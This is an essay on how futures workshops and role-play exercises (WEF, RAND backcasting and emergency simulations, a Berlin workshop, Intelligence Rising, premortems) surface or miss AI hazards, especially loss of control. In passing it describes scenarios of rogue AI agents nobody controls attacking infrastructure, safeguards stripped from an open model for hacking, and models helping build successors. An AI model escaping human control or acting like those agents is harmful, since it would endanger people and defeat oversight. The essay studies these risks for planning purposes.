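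Economists still worry about the transition. Erik Brynjolfsson, whom The Innovator names as a contributor to the Forum's report, helped organise a statement called "We Must Act Now". Hundreds of economists signed it, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

### Hazards outside the brief

Catenacci mentions safety among the large-scale risks the report acknowledges. But the obstacles she lists for the six visions don't include losing control over AI, attacks that use it, or a war between countries racing to build it. She does list concentrated power, which she treats as a problem of company ownership and antitrust law.

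Russell wrote a book about loss of control, so he can't have overlooked it. On the podcast he talked at length about machines with fixed objectives and about social media algorithms that learn to change people's preferences. At a later Forum meeting in Dubai, reported by Zawya, he introduced the question of coexistence with "Even if we fix all the safety problems", then asked what role humans would have when machines could do everything. The workshops are best understood as an attempt to answer that question, which assumes the safety problems have been fixed. A policymaker who read the six visions as a survey of AI risk would wrongly conclude that 150 experts had considered losing control of AI and found it unimportant.

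The omissions also can't be blamed on optimism, because the organisers had no comparison group that did the same exercises without a positive premise. They asked about the economy and invited many economists, and either choice could have kept loss of control off the list even in a pessimistic workshop. The report draws on interviews as well as workshops, so a hazard in it may have come from an economist who never did Masnick's exercises.

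An economic approach can still cover safety. O'Neill and colleagues, who also write about AI and the economy, treat safety, social and environmental risks as connected. They argue that competition and the pursuit of profit and speed push developers away from safety. However, they set out to criticise an economy built on growth, and nobody had asked them to describe a good outcome.

The economic brief is a less convincing explanation for the lack of attention to the environment, because Russell and Bouée had included planetary boundaries in their description of a desirable economy. Yet neither Catenacci nor Haag and Abel mention the environment when they summarise the visions and their obstacles. In the vision of shared prosperity, the world economy is ten times larger. O'Neill and colleagues warn that explosive growth driven by AI could be catastrophic for the environment, because people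 tend to use gains in efficiency to produce and consume more. If they are right, the abundance that makes this future attractive is also its main hazard. Participants who have accepted abundance as part of a good outcome have little reason to question it.

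## RAND's exercise in working back from a good 2045

The World Economic Forum's economic brief did not cover loss of control over AI, and a RAND workshop had a similar exclusion. RAND, an American research organisation that pioneered scenario planning for the military, ran the workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024 with the Long Run Institute, whose staff supplied the history. The organisers asked twelve people to explain how AI had brought about a flourishing world by 2045. The organisers' description, sent out beforehand, said the focus was not on existential risks from AGI, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

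Lempert and colleagues describe the day as a pilot for combining backcasting with history. RAND published their account in April 2025, according to *New Report* (2025), a notice from SIERC, the organisation one of them heads. The account covers each group's morning and afternoon discussions separately, so readers can see which assumptions participants challenged and which hazards they named.

### Why John Robinson started from the end

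John Robinson, the Canadian researcher whose work RAND's team cites for the method, coined the term "energy backcasting" in the early 1980s. He modelled the economy of a chosen future year, estimated how much energy it would use, and asked what would have to happen to get there.

He started from desirable futures because forecasts take dominant trends as given, and he wanted people to consider solving a problem by choice. He meant to compare several futures by their feasibility and their social, environmental and political consequences, not to produce a blueprint. A future that looked desirable at the start could turn out to be infeasible or to have consequences that nobody wanted.

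Backcasting doesn't require a good ending. Robinson wrote in 1990 that it could also address how to avoid undesirable futures, and Kok et al. (2011) note that some backcasting scenarios are pessimistic.

Robinson later let participants choose the future. *Sustainability as a Problem of Design* (Robinson, Carmichael and colleagues, 2006) describes the Georgia Basin project, a five-year study on Canada's west coast in which people built scenarios with a computer model called QUEST, which showed them the trade-offs. Participants usually chose the options they preferred for their own region, such as how to farm or where to build. For the rest of the world, they chose the scenario they thought most likely, because local people can't control it. They could then change the world scenario and see the effect on their region.

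This division addresses much of Kokotajlo's complaint that entrants played on "easy mode", since participants are optimistic only about decisions they could make. RAND's participants had no such model, and they assumed convenient facts as well as good decisions in their scenarios.

### Two scenarios and a best-seller

In the Rising Choir scenario, an open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and helps them decide everything from the location of drinking fountains to the terms of treaties. There are two humanoid robots for every person, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. According to the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, the scenario had won second place in the institute's worldbuilding challenge. Lempert had taught the entrants the technique.

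RAND staff wrote the other scenario, The Singularis, to offer a less decentralised future. In this scenario, people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, AI systems allocate resources, and everyone works about ten hours a week.

Both futures include difficulties. V.O.I.C.E. still has to protect the anonymity of votes and keep out bots. In The Singularis, society risks splitting into augmented and unaugmented people and faces "existential AI hazards", which RAND's staff did not describe further. Rising Choir, by contrast, assumes that regulation and technical limits have kept AI from becoming AGI. Its regulators have banned wireless software updates for the robots because of "past security concerns", but the scenario leaves out what went wrong.

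The day began at 9 with introductions and a presentation of the scenarios. From 10 to 11, two groups chosen in advance each worked on one scenario. They imagined that in 2045 they had written a best-selling book about how AI had surprised people by enabling humanity to flourish. They had to say what people did between 2025 and 2030, how later events played out, and which surprises helped or hindered. At 11:15 a journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson for each group as if the book had just come out.

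Staff from the Long Run Institute presented three historical case studies during an hour-long lunch. The groups then spent an hour reworking their stories and reported back. The last session, on near-term policy, lasted 45 minutes.

### Participants argued with the premise

The Rising Choir group spent much of its morning criticising the scenario. Members doubted that a decentralised tool would emerge while large companies dominate AI, or that it would give enough weight to expert knowledge. They also questioned the scenario's economic growth, because new technology has not always raised productivity. They had good reason to question it, since growing twentyfold between 2024 and 2045 would take about 15 per cent a year, while the highest estimate in the workshop's reading material, from the consultancy McKinsey, was that AI might add 3.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in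 advanced economies.

The Singularis group challenged its scenario too, but it also worked out a path to it and found hazards along the way. Patients with chronic diseases would ask for AI augmentation as treatment, regulators would approve it, and the treatments would gradually give people abilities beyond those of any ordinary human. Because this path ran through medicine, the group had to ask where treatment ends and who decides who gets augmented. Members noted that 60 per cent of Americans have a chronic condition. They also wondered about augmentations that would make people better criminals.

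RAND's scenario had already mentioned a split between augmented and unaugmented people. The group added one way it could come about, which is more useful to a health regulator than the mention alone. We would expect this kind of benefit if Yelizarova's argument for hopeful futures is right.

| Session | Rising Choir group | The Singularis group |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Companies monopolise AI tools; government reacts too slowly; countries disagree over data and free speech; workers need retraining | Unequal access to augmentation; augmented criminals; loss of the status that comes from work; disputes over how to share the economic surplus |
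| Afternoon | People game new systems; longer lives have unforeseen effects; a political or economic shock provokes a backlash | Large companies capture regulation; governments and universities lack expertise; rules slow innovation or fail to keep up with it |

In the afternoon, the Rising Choir group even suggested that a backlash could bring about the scenario's radical decentralisation and still lead to an undesirable outcome. In the closing discussion, many participants from both groups expected economic power to become concentrated. They worried that dependence on a few providers of cloud computing or data storage could create risks for the whole economy.

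The engineer in the invented hospital session kept a very similar worry to herself. RAND's guests could object more easily, since most of them were used to speaking up and they were criticising futures that other people had written. Lempert and colleagues also mention no rule against disputing the scenarios. The workshop started from a positive premise but did not require optimism, so it is weak evidence about what happens when organisers forbid objections.

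### Why nobody pursued loss of control

The published discussions do not include an AI system that people cannot control among their hazards, though both groups came close to the subject. The Rising Choir group argued in the afternoon that AI would be less transformative than some expect and would "certainly not be a technological singularity". RAND defines a singularity as the moment when technology escapes human control and repeatedly improves itself until it surpasses all human intelligence. By that definition, the group considered loss of control and dismissed it, although members may have meant only that change would be gradual.

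The Singularis group discussed the open letters in which scientists had warned of existential risk from AI. But its interest was in the licensing rules that large companies then proposed, which could be read as attempts at regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves. Both concerns can be justified at once, because a company may exploit a true warning.

The Rising Choir group's certainty now looks misplaced. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's research division released internal data on models that had begun to help build their successors. This is an early form of the self-improvement that the group ruled out, though it is not a singularity.

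The positive premise is the least convincing explanation for the pattern. A good future can still include near misses, and RAND's own staff had put existential hazards into one of the good futures. Participants who were willing to say their scenario might end badly could also have raised loss of control.

The written exclusion explains the silence better. Everyone had been notified that existential risk was not the focus, and one group's scenario ruled out AGI. The groups had only two hours to work on their stories, so a considerate participant would probably have left the subject alone. Still, being asked to set a subject aside is no reason to think it unimportant, and the Rising Choir group went beyond the request by predicting that there would be no singularity.

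That prediction may have more to do with who was invited. The twelve participants included senior business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had a connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute. People with this experience know a lot about monopolies and lobbying, which are among the hazards the group discussed at greatest length. Lempert and colleagues don't mention any participant who specialised in AI safety.

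Other conveners can start from the assumption that AGI has arrived. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto, did so in July 2025 with a workshop on civilisation after AGI, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Given that premise, participants were unlikely to assume that AI would remain an ordinary technology.

This ranking of the explanations is a judgement, because RAND's workshop combined all three conditions and had no comparison group. A simple check would be to repeat the workshop with similar guests and the same scenarios, but without the sentence about existential risk.

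### History as a check on imagined futures

The organisers hoped history would make participants' stories more realistic. They also expected it to free participants' imaginations, since the past shows how different a society can be from today's.

The first case study, *Brave New Worlds*, was about machines that displace workers. In Britain's industrial revolution, wages took roughly 70 years to catch up with productivity, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Some recent research suggests wages recovered sooner. Even so, anyone who describes shared prosperity in 2045 should explain why the delay was so much shorter this time.

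*Boom and Bust* dealt with investment and growth. Thomas Edison began distributing electricity in 1882, but it took about 40 years to have a significant effect on the economy. Railways, bicycles and the internet all went through financial bubbles, which can scare investors away from a technology that still needs funding.

The last case study, *Monopoly's Moment and Markets of the Mind*, covered the trusts and utilities of about 1880 to 1920 and the laws that restrained them. Some private utilities asked for regulation to avoid something worse, such as public ownership. Companies that ask for rules today may have similar motives.

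Lempert and colleagues observe that the groups mostly criticised the scenarios and sketched familiar paths in the morning, then took a broader view of institutions and policy after lunch. They think the case studies helped cause this shift. This is plausible, especially since the afternoon's discussion of regulation and investment closely follows the case studies. But participants had received all 30 pages of history before the workshop, so it was available to them in the morning too. They had also had an hour to make their objections and might have moved on anyway.

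The choice of cases probably influenced which hazards came to mind. All three case studies compare AI with technologies that changed the economy. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, also considers nuclear technology and genetic engineering. He suggests that international governance like that for nuclear technology might suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* draws on the early nuclear weapons complex and biotechnology.

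A group that had discussed nuclear weapons over lunch might have talked more about accidents and the spread of dangerous technology. But there is no historical example of a machine that can outthink the people who built it. History is therefore more useful for checking promises of rapid wealth than for judging a hazard without precedent, and participants may even find the lack of precedent reassuring.

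### What the organisers would change

Lempert and colleagues recommend inviting a wider range of people, including members of civil society and ordinary citizens, and using more detailed scenarios backed by data. They would also let participants create their own scenarios, as Robinson and colleagues did, even if this meant extending the workshop to two days. Participants would then feel more ownership of the result and could concentrate on the problems they considered most pressing.

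However, this might make a workshop worse at finding hazards if people are less critical of futures they wrote themselves. Groups could swap futures and criticize each other's, as Masnick's groups did with their dashboards.

The authors also want a formal test of their method, which the pilot lacked. They suggest surveying participants before and after, analysing what they say, and comparing workshops with and without the historical case studies. That comparison would measure the effect of the case studies, but not of the positive premise. Testing the premise would require a separate comparison of groups with and without it, in which someone counts the hazards each group raises without knowing which group is which.

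That person would need recordings, since RAND's account draws on notes taken by three people. Its summary of the Singularis group's afternoon cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that developers can build useful AI cheaply. DeepSeek existed in June 2024 but became famous for this only in January 2025. A well-informed participant may have mentioned it, or the authors may have added the example while writing up the notes.

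## Exercises that start from crisis or from several futures

The Future of Life Institute, the World Economic Forum and RAND had no comparison groups, but exercises with other premises can serve as a rough substitute. The organisers invited different people and asked different questions, so contrasts between the exercises are only suggestive, unlike the results of a controlled experiment.

### Three versions of Berlin in 2036

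The closest thing to a comparison is an afternoon workshop held in Berlin on 8 May 2026. SCRIPTS, a research cluster that studies liberal societies and their critics, ran it with Otherland, a science fiction bookshop. SCRIPTS's announcement, *Contested Futures* (2026), asked how AI might transform liberal societies over the next ten years. Seventeen people came, including the head of AI at a Bavarian company and a retired IT specialist, according to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026).

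The organisers asked one group to develop a dystopian future, another a utopian future and a third an ambivalent future. Each group had about five members and a coach who knew science fiction well. All three had to keep their stories plausible and concrete.

The political scientist Isabella Hermann coached the utopian group. In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (2026), she admits she had been sceptical of utopias. Positive visions in her earlier workshops had often been clichéd or had relied on unrealistic ideas about human nature. This group first listed the uses of AI it wanted to see, such as fairer healthcare and digital assistants that help citizens deal with public offices. It then described a day in the life of a teenager called Kai, with AI mostly in the background.

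Before the group could describe anything good, though, it had to fix the politics in its scenario by breaking up monopolies, socialising the profits of technology companies and introducing a basic income. This is what we would expect from Yelizarova's argument for hopeful futures.

| Assigned future | Life in 2036 | Hazards in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Dystopian | An insurance AI decides whose dental treatment is worth paying for; Berlin's Olympic ceremony turns out to be a live stream | Mass unemployment among professionals, gig work below the minimum wage, predictive policing, public services that depend on untaxed technology companies |
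| Ambivalent | Pupils in one district share a free school AI; pupils in a richer one learn from a premium system instead of teachers | Unequal schooling, constant assessment by AI, noise from data centres, summer water shortages |
| Utopian | AI is a learning "buddy", and people build a skate park in record time because bureaucracy has almost vanished | Monopolies, private capture of profits and loss of income, all as problems that society has solved; divisive algorithms, which the law forbids |

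The utopian and dystopian groups largely agreed about what was wrong, but the dystopian group went further in explaining how the harm would come about. *Dystopian Scenario*, which Theresa Hannig (2026) wrote with the group, describes companies that replace their office staff while AI is cheap. When prices rise, many can no longer afford the better models, but their managers won't rehire people because that would mean admitting a mistake. The companies end up with mediocre AI at a high cost. The utopian group's basic income would help the people who lost their jobs, but it wouldn't require anyone to work out why employers never took them back.

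Some of the bureaucracy that delays a project like the skate park exists so that neighbours can object, and a group enjoying its new park has little reason to mention the neighbours.

None of the three futures features an AI system that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Hannig's comes closest, because nobody in it could slow AI down even if they wanted to, but the cause is dependence on the companies that supply it. The ambivalent group's coach, Jens Lubbadeh, remarked that "nobody simply talked the apocalypse into existence". Even people asked to imagine a bad future wrote about unemployment and dentistry instead of an AI takeover. This weakens the case for blaming optimism when a positive workshop leaves takeover out. The question about liberal societies may have pointed all three groups towards politics and daily life.

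One afternoon with three small groups can't settle the matter, especially as each group had a different coach. SCRIPTS explains that the coaches wrote their texts after the session, so some details may be theirs. For example, the data centres in the ambivalent story, SCRIPTS's *AI Futures in Tension* (2026), might have come from the group or from Lubbadeh.

### Measures for a slow future and a fast one

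The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups. With the Windfall Trust, it invited 46 people to Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. About a third came from industry, including leading AI laboratories, and most of the rest from trade unions and civil society. The organisers asked them all to examine two versions of 2030 and work back to actions worth starting in 2026 under either one.

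Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes the two scenarios. In the "Slow" future, AI keeps improving, but more slowly over time, and mainly affects office work. More people have unpredictable incomes or fewer hours than they want, but headline unemployment never rises enough to prompt a political response. In the "Fast" future, AI and robotics advance so quickly that jobs disappear faster than new ones arrive, and most of the gains go to asset owners. The organisers based them partly on work by the OECD, whose paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* sets out four possible paths.

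Neither future is good, and the organisers had already written the main hazards into both. Participants mostly judged remedies, revising a starter list of proposals in small groups and then voting. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports support in the American discussions for taxing wealth generated by AI, extending collective bargaining and reforming unemployment insurance. The global discussions favoured open-source models trained on local data, and public procurement rules that require impact assessments.

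Using two scenarios helped show which remedies might work in only one. American participants generally wanted more training in both futures. Participants in the global discussions were more likely to see training as useful in the Slow future, and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the Fast one. Many people also worried that the measures under discussion were too small for the Fast future, which they would have had less reason to do if the organisers had shown them only the Slow one.

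However, when participants look for actions that suit every future, a measure that is vital in a fast future but unnecessary in a slow one may do badly in the vote. In the global discussions, participants objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use to review their effects. They preferred to deal with risks through design and regulation before release. That is sensible for risks that are visible before release, but some may not be.

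Written scenarios can also show how one development might help or harm. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. In one scenario, AI progress slows while freely available models spread. In the happier ending, these models keep prices low and make AI widely accessible. In the other, progress picks up again, people strip the safeguards from a powerful open model, and criminals use the result for automated hacking. A workshop that considered only the first ending could easily record open models only as a benefit. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also gives policymakers five futures to test their assumptions against.

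### Opening with an emergency

RAND's backcasting workshop set existential risk aside, but another RAND team builds exercises around AI emergencies. In a Day After AGI exercise, 10 to 16 people hold a two-hour meeting about a crisis, often playing the President's senior national security advisers. They hear the first news, discuss what to recommend, and then receive an update, usually that the crisis has worsened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that the American government will probably develop much of its AGI policy in response to particular incidents, so it should practice responding to such incidents.

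RAND has published several reports under the title *Infinite Potential*, each on a different scenario. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover Two Moonshots, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover Viral Uplift.

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; an American company then says it has crossed the threshold and asks for government support |
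| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles; the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls |
| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 participants | The accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic |

These 20 runs are a small part of the programme, since RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher involved, says their subjects range from economic disruption to rogue AI agents.

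Loss of control came up in every run of Robot Insurgency because RAND had built it into the exercise, so this isn't evidence that participants would have thought of it themselves. The hazards they added are more informative. In all four runs, participants argued about who was behind the attack and saw that a wrong answer could be disastrous. An attack by China might call for military mobilisation, but an attack by rogue AI agents would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, which would be very difficult during a mobilisation. People who discuss loss of control in the abstract may never notice this problem.

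Participants also found hazards in the remedies. They wanted the power to shut down infected robots and other machines, but in two runs they raised concerns about security and civil rights. Both runs included backcasting, in which participants considered what the government could have done before the crisis. Smith and colleagues don't compare these runs with ones that skipped backcasting, so the link between backcasting and these concerns may be a coincidence.

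In Two Moonshots, participants responded to the same emergency with different worries. Those most concerned about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. A crisis premise can therefore lead some participants to recommend an action that others consider the main hazard.

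### A race without a fixed ending

The role-play game Intelligence Rising starts close to the present and lets players decide what happens. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports on more than 30 early events, each with between three and 70 participants. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on another 43 games, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

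In the later version, teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. They choose policies and invest in research, and the facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Several dangers came up repeatedly. Companies raced each other while assuring governments that they cared about safety. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the winner from deploying its system. No team in any of these games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator nearly always offered the choice explicitly. Ignorance can't explain much of this, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training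 to.

Intelligence Rising is especially useful for testing agreements. An entrant in the Future of Life Institute's contest could write that the great powers had formed a lasting alliance, and had to judge alone whether that was plausible. In Intelligence Rising, other players test the agreement. The game's facilitator may secretly ask each party to a treaty whether it will comply, and usually at least one cheats. Some games end well, most often when states coordinate or pause before reaching the most advanced systems, so players can learn what a good outcome requires without having to assume one.

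However, the designers biased the game toward crises. One of their aims was to make players aware of catastrophic risks. They made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, although real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. They also wrote the rules so that companies would pull ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so the finding by Gruetzemacher and colleagues that governments were usually too slow is partly a result of those rules.

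The evidence is also less systematic than one might expect from 43 games. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the games. They noticed that players tended to begin with privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, then move on to catastrophic risks. Playing may have broadened the players' view, but they may also have moved on because the technology in the game had become more dangerous by then.

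The added structure of the later games may have narrowed the range of topics. In the early games, players chose their own roles, and Avin and colleagues list 21 topics that came up, including religion, health, the environment, social robots and new social movements. The 12 recurring patterns from the later games are nearly all about rivalry, including espionage, Taiwan, elections and the supply of chips. A player who runs a government or a large company has few reasons to spend a turn on religion. Some of the breadth may have survived, though, because a list of recurring patterns leaves out topics that arose only once.

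Players could also reject a hazard when no rule required them to be optimistic. Many resisted a scenario in which one company became rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect a failure of imagination, and point to the East India Company's power in the eighteenth century as a precedent.

### What an emergency leaves out

A crisis premise also distorts a list of hazards, but in a different direction. By Bayes' rule, assuming that the future is not good raises the probability of an AI takeover but can lower the probability of large-scale job loss. An emergency exercise goes further by treating one hazard as certain and giving participants two hours to deal with it.

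Exercises that start from a crisis are worst at revealing harms that build up slowly. RAND sets its crises only 12 to 18 months ahead and tells participants to assume that technology and world politics have not changed much, so a harm that needs ten years to develop can't happen in that time. Such an exercise would miss the falling hours and unstable pay in the Partnership on AI's Slow future, as well as the invented hospitals' gradual dependence on one supplier, because neither becomes an emergency at any single moment. RAND does cover economic disruption, but only when it arrives suddenly enough to justify a meeting of the President's advisers.

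The choice of roles adds to the problem because, as Avin and colleagues acknowledge, their game takes the viewpoint of powerful actors rather than marginalised people. Presidents and chief executives would learn that clerks' pay was shrinking only after it showed up in statistics.

People deciding which machines to unplug are also unlikely to ask what society loses without them. RAND's participants recognised part of this loss. They expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects and wanted estimates of them. But such estimates cover only services that people already use. If fear of another attack led hospitals to abandon a diagnostic tool before its launch, the estimates would not include the patients it would have helped.

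Simulating an emergency also favours certain remedies. The three capabilities that Smith and colleagues prioritise are rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. All three require work before a crisis, so the exercise encouraged prevention of a kind. But these capabilities would help a country survive rogue AI agents and do little to stop a developer from creating them. Procurement rules and better unemployment insurance, which did well at the Partnership on AI's workshop, are the sort of undramatic measures that people have little time to consider in a simulated emergency.

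An alarming premise doesn't always narrow the discussion, though. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a session whose scenario was that AI could effectively replace every job by 2030. Participants arrived with ideas about retraining and basic income, and left asking what human participation in the economy was for. Participants in Russell and Bouée's workshops came to much the same question after starting from a future that was supposed to be good. Machines could do nearly all the work in both scenarios, and this may have shaped the discussions more than whether the organisers presented the future as a hope or a threat.

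### Criticism before fantasy

Organisers don't have to keep one premise for the whole session. The Austrian writer Robert Jungk and his colleague Norbert Müllert developed the "future workshop" for citizens who had little say in official planning, and described it in *Future Workshops*, published in English in 1987. Participants begin by listing everything they dislike about the present situation. Next they turn their complaints into wishes and imagine solutions, and nobody may object that an idea is too expensive or politically impossible. They wait until the last phase to ask which ideas could work and plan how to carry them out.

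The middle phase requires optimism, but by then participants have already posted their complaints on the wall. A participant worried about monopolies doesn't have to spoil anyone's fantasy by mentioning them. The utopian group in Berlin followed a similar order on its own, dealing with monopolies and untaxed profits before it imagined Kai's day.

This order suits problems that people have already experienced. Patients can complain about a chatbot that misunderstood them, and nurses about software that wastes their time. Nobody has yet experienced an AI system permanently escaping human control, so that hazard will come up only if the facilitator also asks about fears.

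Criticism at the start also comes too early to catch dangers that the fantasy itself creates. The group might wish for a city where AI approves every building project within a day. In the final phase, they would consider whether the city could afford it, which is a different question from whether anyone could stop a bad project. At the Augmented Intelligence Summit, by contrast, red teams attacked Earth 2045 only after participants had built it. A workshop could include criticism both before and after the fantasy phase, but the day would be longer.

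## Premortems: assuming the plan has failed

Jungk and Müllert gave criticism a whole phase of their future workshop, but a premortem needs only a few minutes of writing and one or two rounds in which participants take turns speaking. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it for project teams. As he explained in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), too many people keep their reservations to themselves during planning, when the team could still act on them. Like mandated optimism, a premortem requires participants to accept an outcome without disputing it, but the outcome is that the plan has failed.

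### Klein's procedure

1. The team hears the plan, if it doesn't know it already.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally consider it impolitic to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and nobody repeats one. They continue until they have recorded all of them.
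5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The wording matters to Klein. The leader of a premortem says that the project has failed and asks why, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. The consultancy Anecdote reproduces a longer script in which the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a "total, embarrassing, devastating failure", after which the team members no longer talk to each other. Some facilitators also review the list of problems every three or four months to see whether any have begun.

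If the invented hospital session had ended with a premortem, the engineer who worried about dependence on one supplier would have been asked to write down reasons the plan had failed. She could have included her worry without spoiling anyone's picture of a good future.

Klein supports the method largely with anecdotes. In a premortem at one very large company, an executive imagined that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Another team was working on software for military air campaign planners. In the premortem, a member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so it would take hours to run. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

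A team asked to explain why its AI product failed may well give ordinary reasons, such as budgets, laptops and departing executives. A product can also make money while harming people, and its makers may not consider that a failure. Anyone who wants to hear about loss of control over AI probably has to tell the team what kind of disaster to assume.

EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed data from almost eight years of premortems and concluded that they identify risks far more efficiently than other techniques. Teams found up to 60 risks, and worked out how to handle them, in about half a day. Even a list that long can omit the most important risk. The aim, according to *Premortem Method of Risk Assessment* on Gary Klein's website, is to raise a plan's success rate, which is much harder to demonstrate.

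### Noticing a problem and mentioning it

In a class on premortems at a conference in Orlando in 2022, Klein demonstrated the silence he wants to break (McDermott, 2023). He gave the audience time to review the workshop agenda, then asked whether anyone had questions or comments about the plan. Nobody spoke. McDermott, who was in the audience, had noticed some oddities in the order of events but explained them away. She didn't realise that the question was part of the lesson.

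She had taken part in one of Klein's premortems about twenty years earlier, and remembered feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged. This pressure can be useful, because it leads newcomers to look clever by raising criticisms that might make them look difficult in an ordinary meeting.

So a premortem might get people to mention problems they have already noticed, or it might help them think of new ones. The story about the algorithm is mostly about people speaking up, since the silent team member knew about the laptops and the developers knew about the shortcut. In another of Klein's stories, a senior executive suggested that a research project's imagined failure happened because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints during a 90-minute kickoff meeting. The executive may have already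 known about the problem, or may have thought of it only when asked to explain a failure. A panel discussing AI systems that nobody has built yet needs help thinking of hazards more than it needs permission to mention them.

### The misquoted 30 per cent

As evidence that the method helps people think, Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that an event has already happened. Klein wrote that this increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent, and people who recommend premortems often repeat the claim in this form.

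As Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, the experiment compared people who imagined that an event had definitely happened with people who considered that it might happen, and counted the reasons each group gave. Certainty led to about 30 per cent more reasons, but the researchers did not assess their quality, so the experiment did not show whether those reasons were more likely to be correct.

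Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who consider a possible failure give ten reasons for it, of which four are right, and people who treat the failure as certain give thirteen. If the three extra reasons are as good as the others, about five of the thirteen are right. If the extra reasons are all wrong, only four are right, and the proportion falls from 40 to 31 per cent. Mitchell and her colleagues' result is compatible with either case.

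More reasons may still be useful in hazard identification, because a false alarm only wastes time later, whereas nobody can assess a hazard that isn't on the list.

The effect also seems to come from treating the outcome as certain rather than from imagining failure. Organisers who tell participants that AI has turned out well by 2045 also present the outcome as certain. If the effect carries over, this premise should help participants explain a good future in more detail, but the extra reasons they give would be reasons for success.

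### Comparisons with other methods

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, compared premortems with other ways of reviewing a plan. According to Collins, they asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 (swine flu) under five conditions. Some imagined that the plan had failed, while others listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. Those who imagined failure lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who made either kind of list.

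The premortem group and the cons-only group both looked for faults, but the premortem group lost more confidence. Assuming that the plan had definitely failed seems to have lowered confidence beyond the effect of looking for faults.

The students' drop in confidence was an improvement only if they had been overconfident. They were judging a plan on paper, so there was no result to show whether their lower confidence was more accurate. Their confidence rose again after they thought of solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. That group may have fixed more of the plan's problems, or it may have had more confidence to regain.

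Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, came closer to testing whether people found the right risks. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem technique, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which detonates a weapon when it gets near its target, to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The researchers based this scenario on a historical project whose planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks.

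A panel of senior academics judged the teams' work without knowing which technique each had used. It rated every risk for creativity and plausibility and counted those scoring above 70 on both as "quality risks". Premortem teams found significantly more of these and recommended better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying the risks that the real planners had missed.

This is the best evidence that premortems help people find real hazards as well as write longer lists, but it is limited. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were only 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique, and one engineer who happened to know about fuses could have changed a team's result considerably. All the teams also worked on the same scenario. Gallop reports in his dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, that the premortem was superior in three of his hypothesis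 tests, which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

It is also unclear why the premortem teams did better. Brainstorming usually requires people to hold back criticism, so the freedom to criticise may have helped them, rather than the assumption of failure. Gallop and colleagues credit the method with overcoming "deliberate ignorance" and helping team members offer different perspectives. That explanation would apply to any method that makes criticism acceptable.

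Gallop and colleagues' panel could mark some of the teams' answers because the correct ones were already known from the real project. No panel can yet do this for a list of reasons why AI went badly by 2045. Organisers of AI workshops can only hope that a method that works for torpedoes will also work for a technology without a comparable history.

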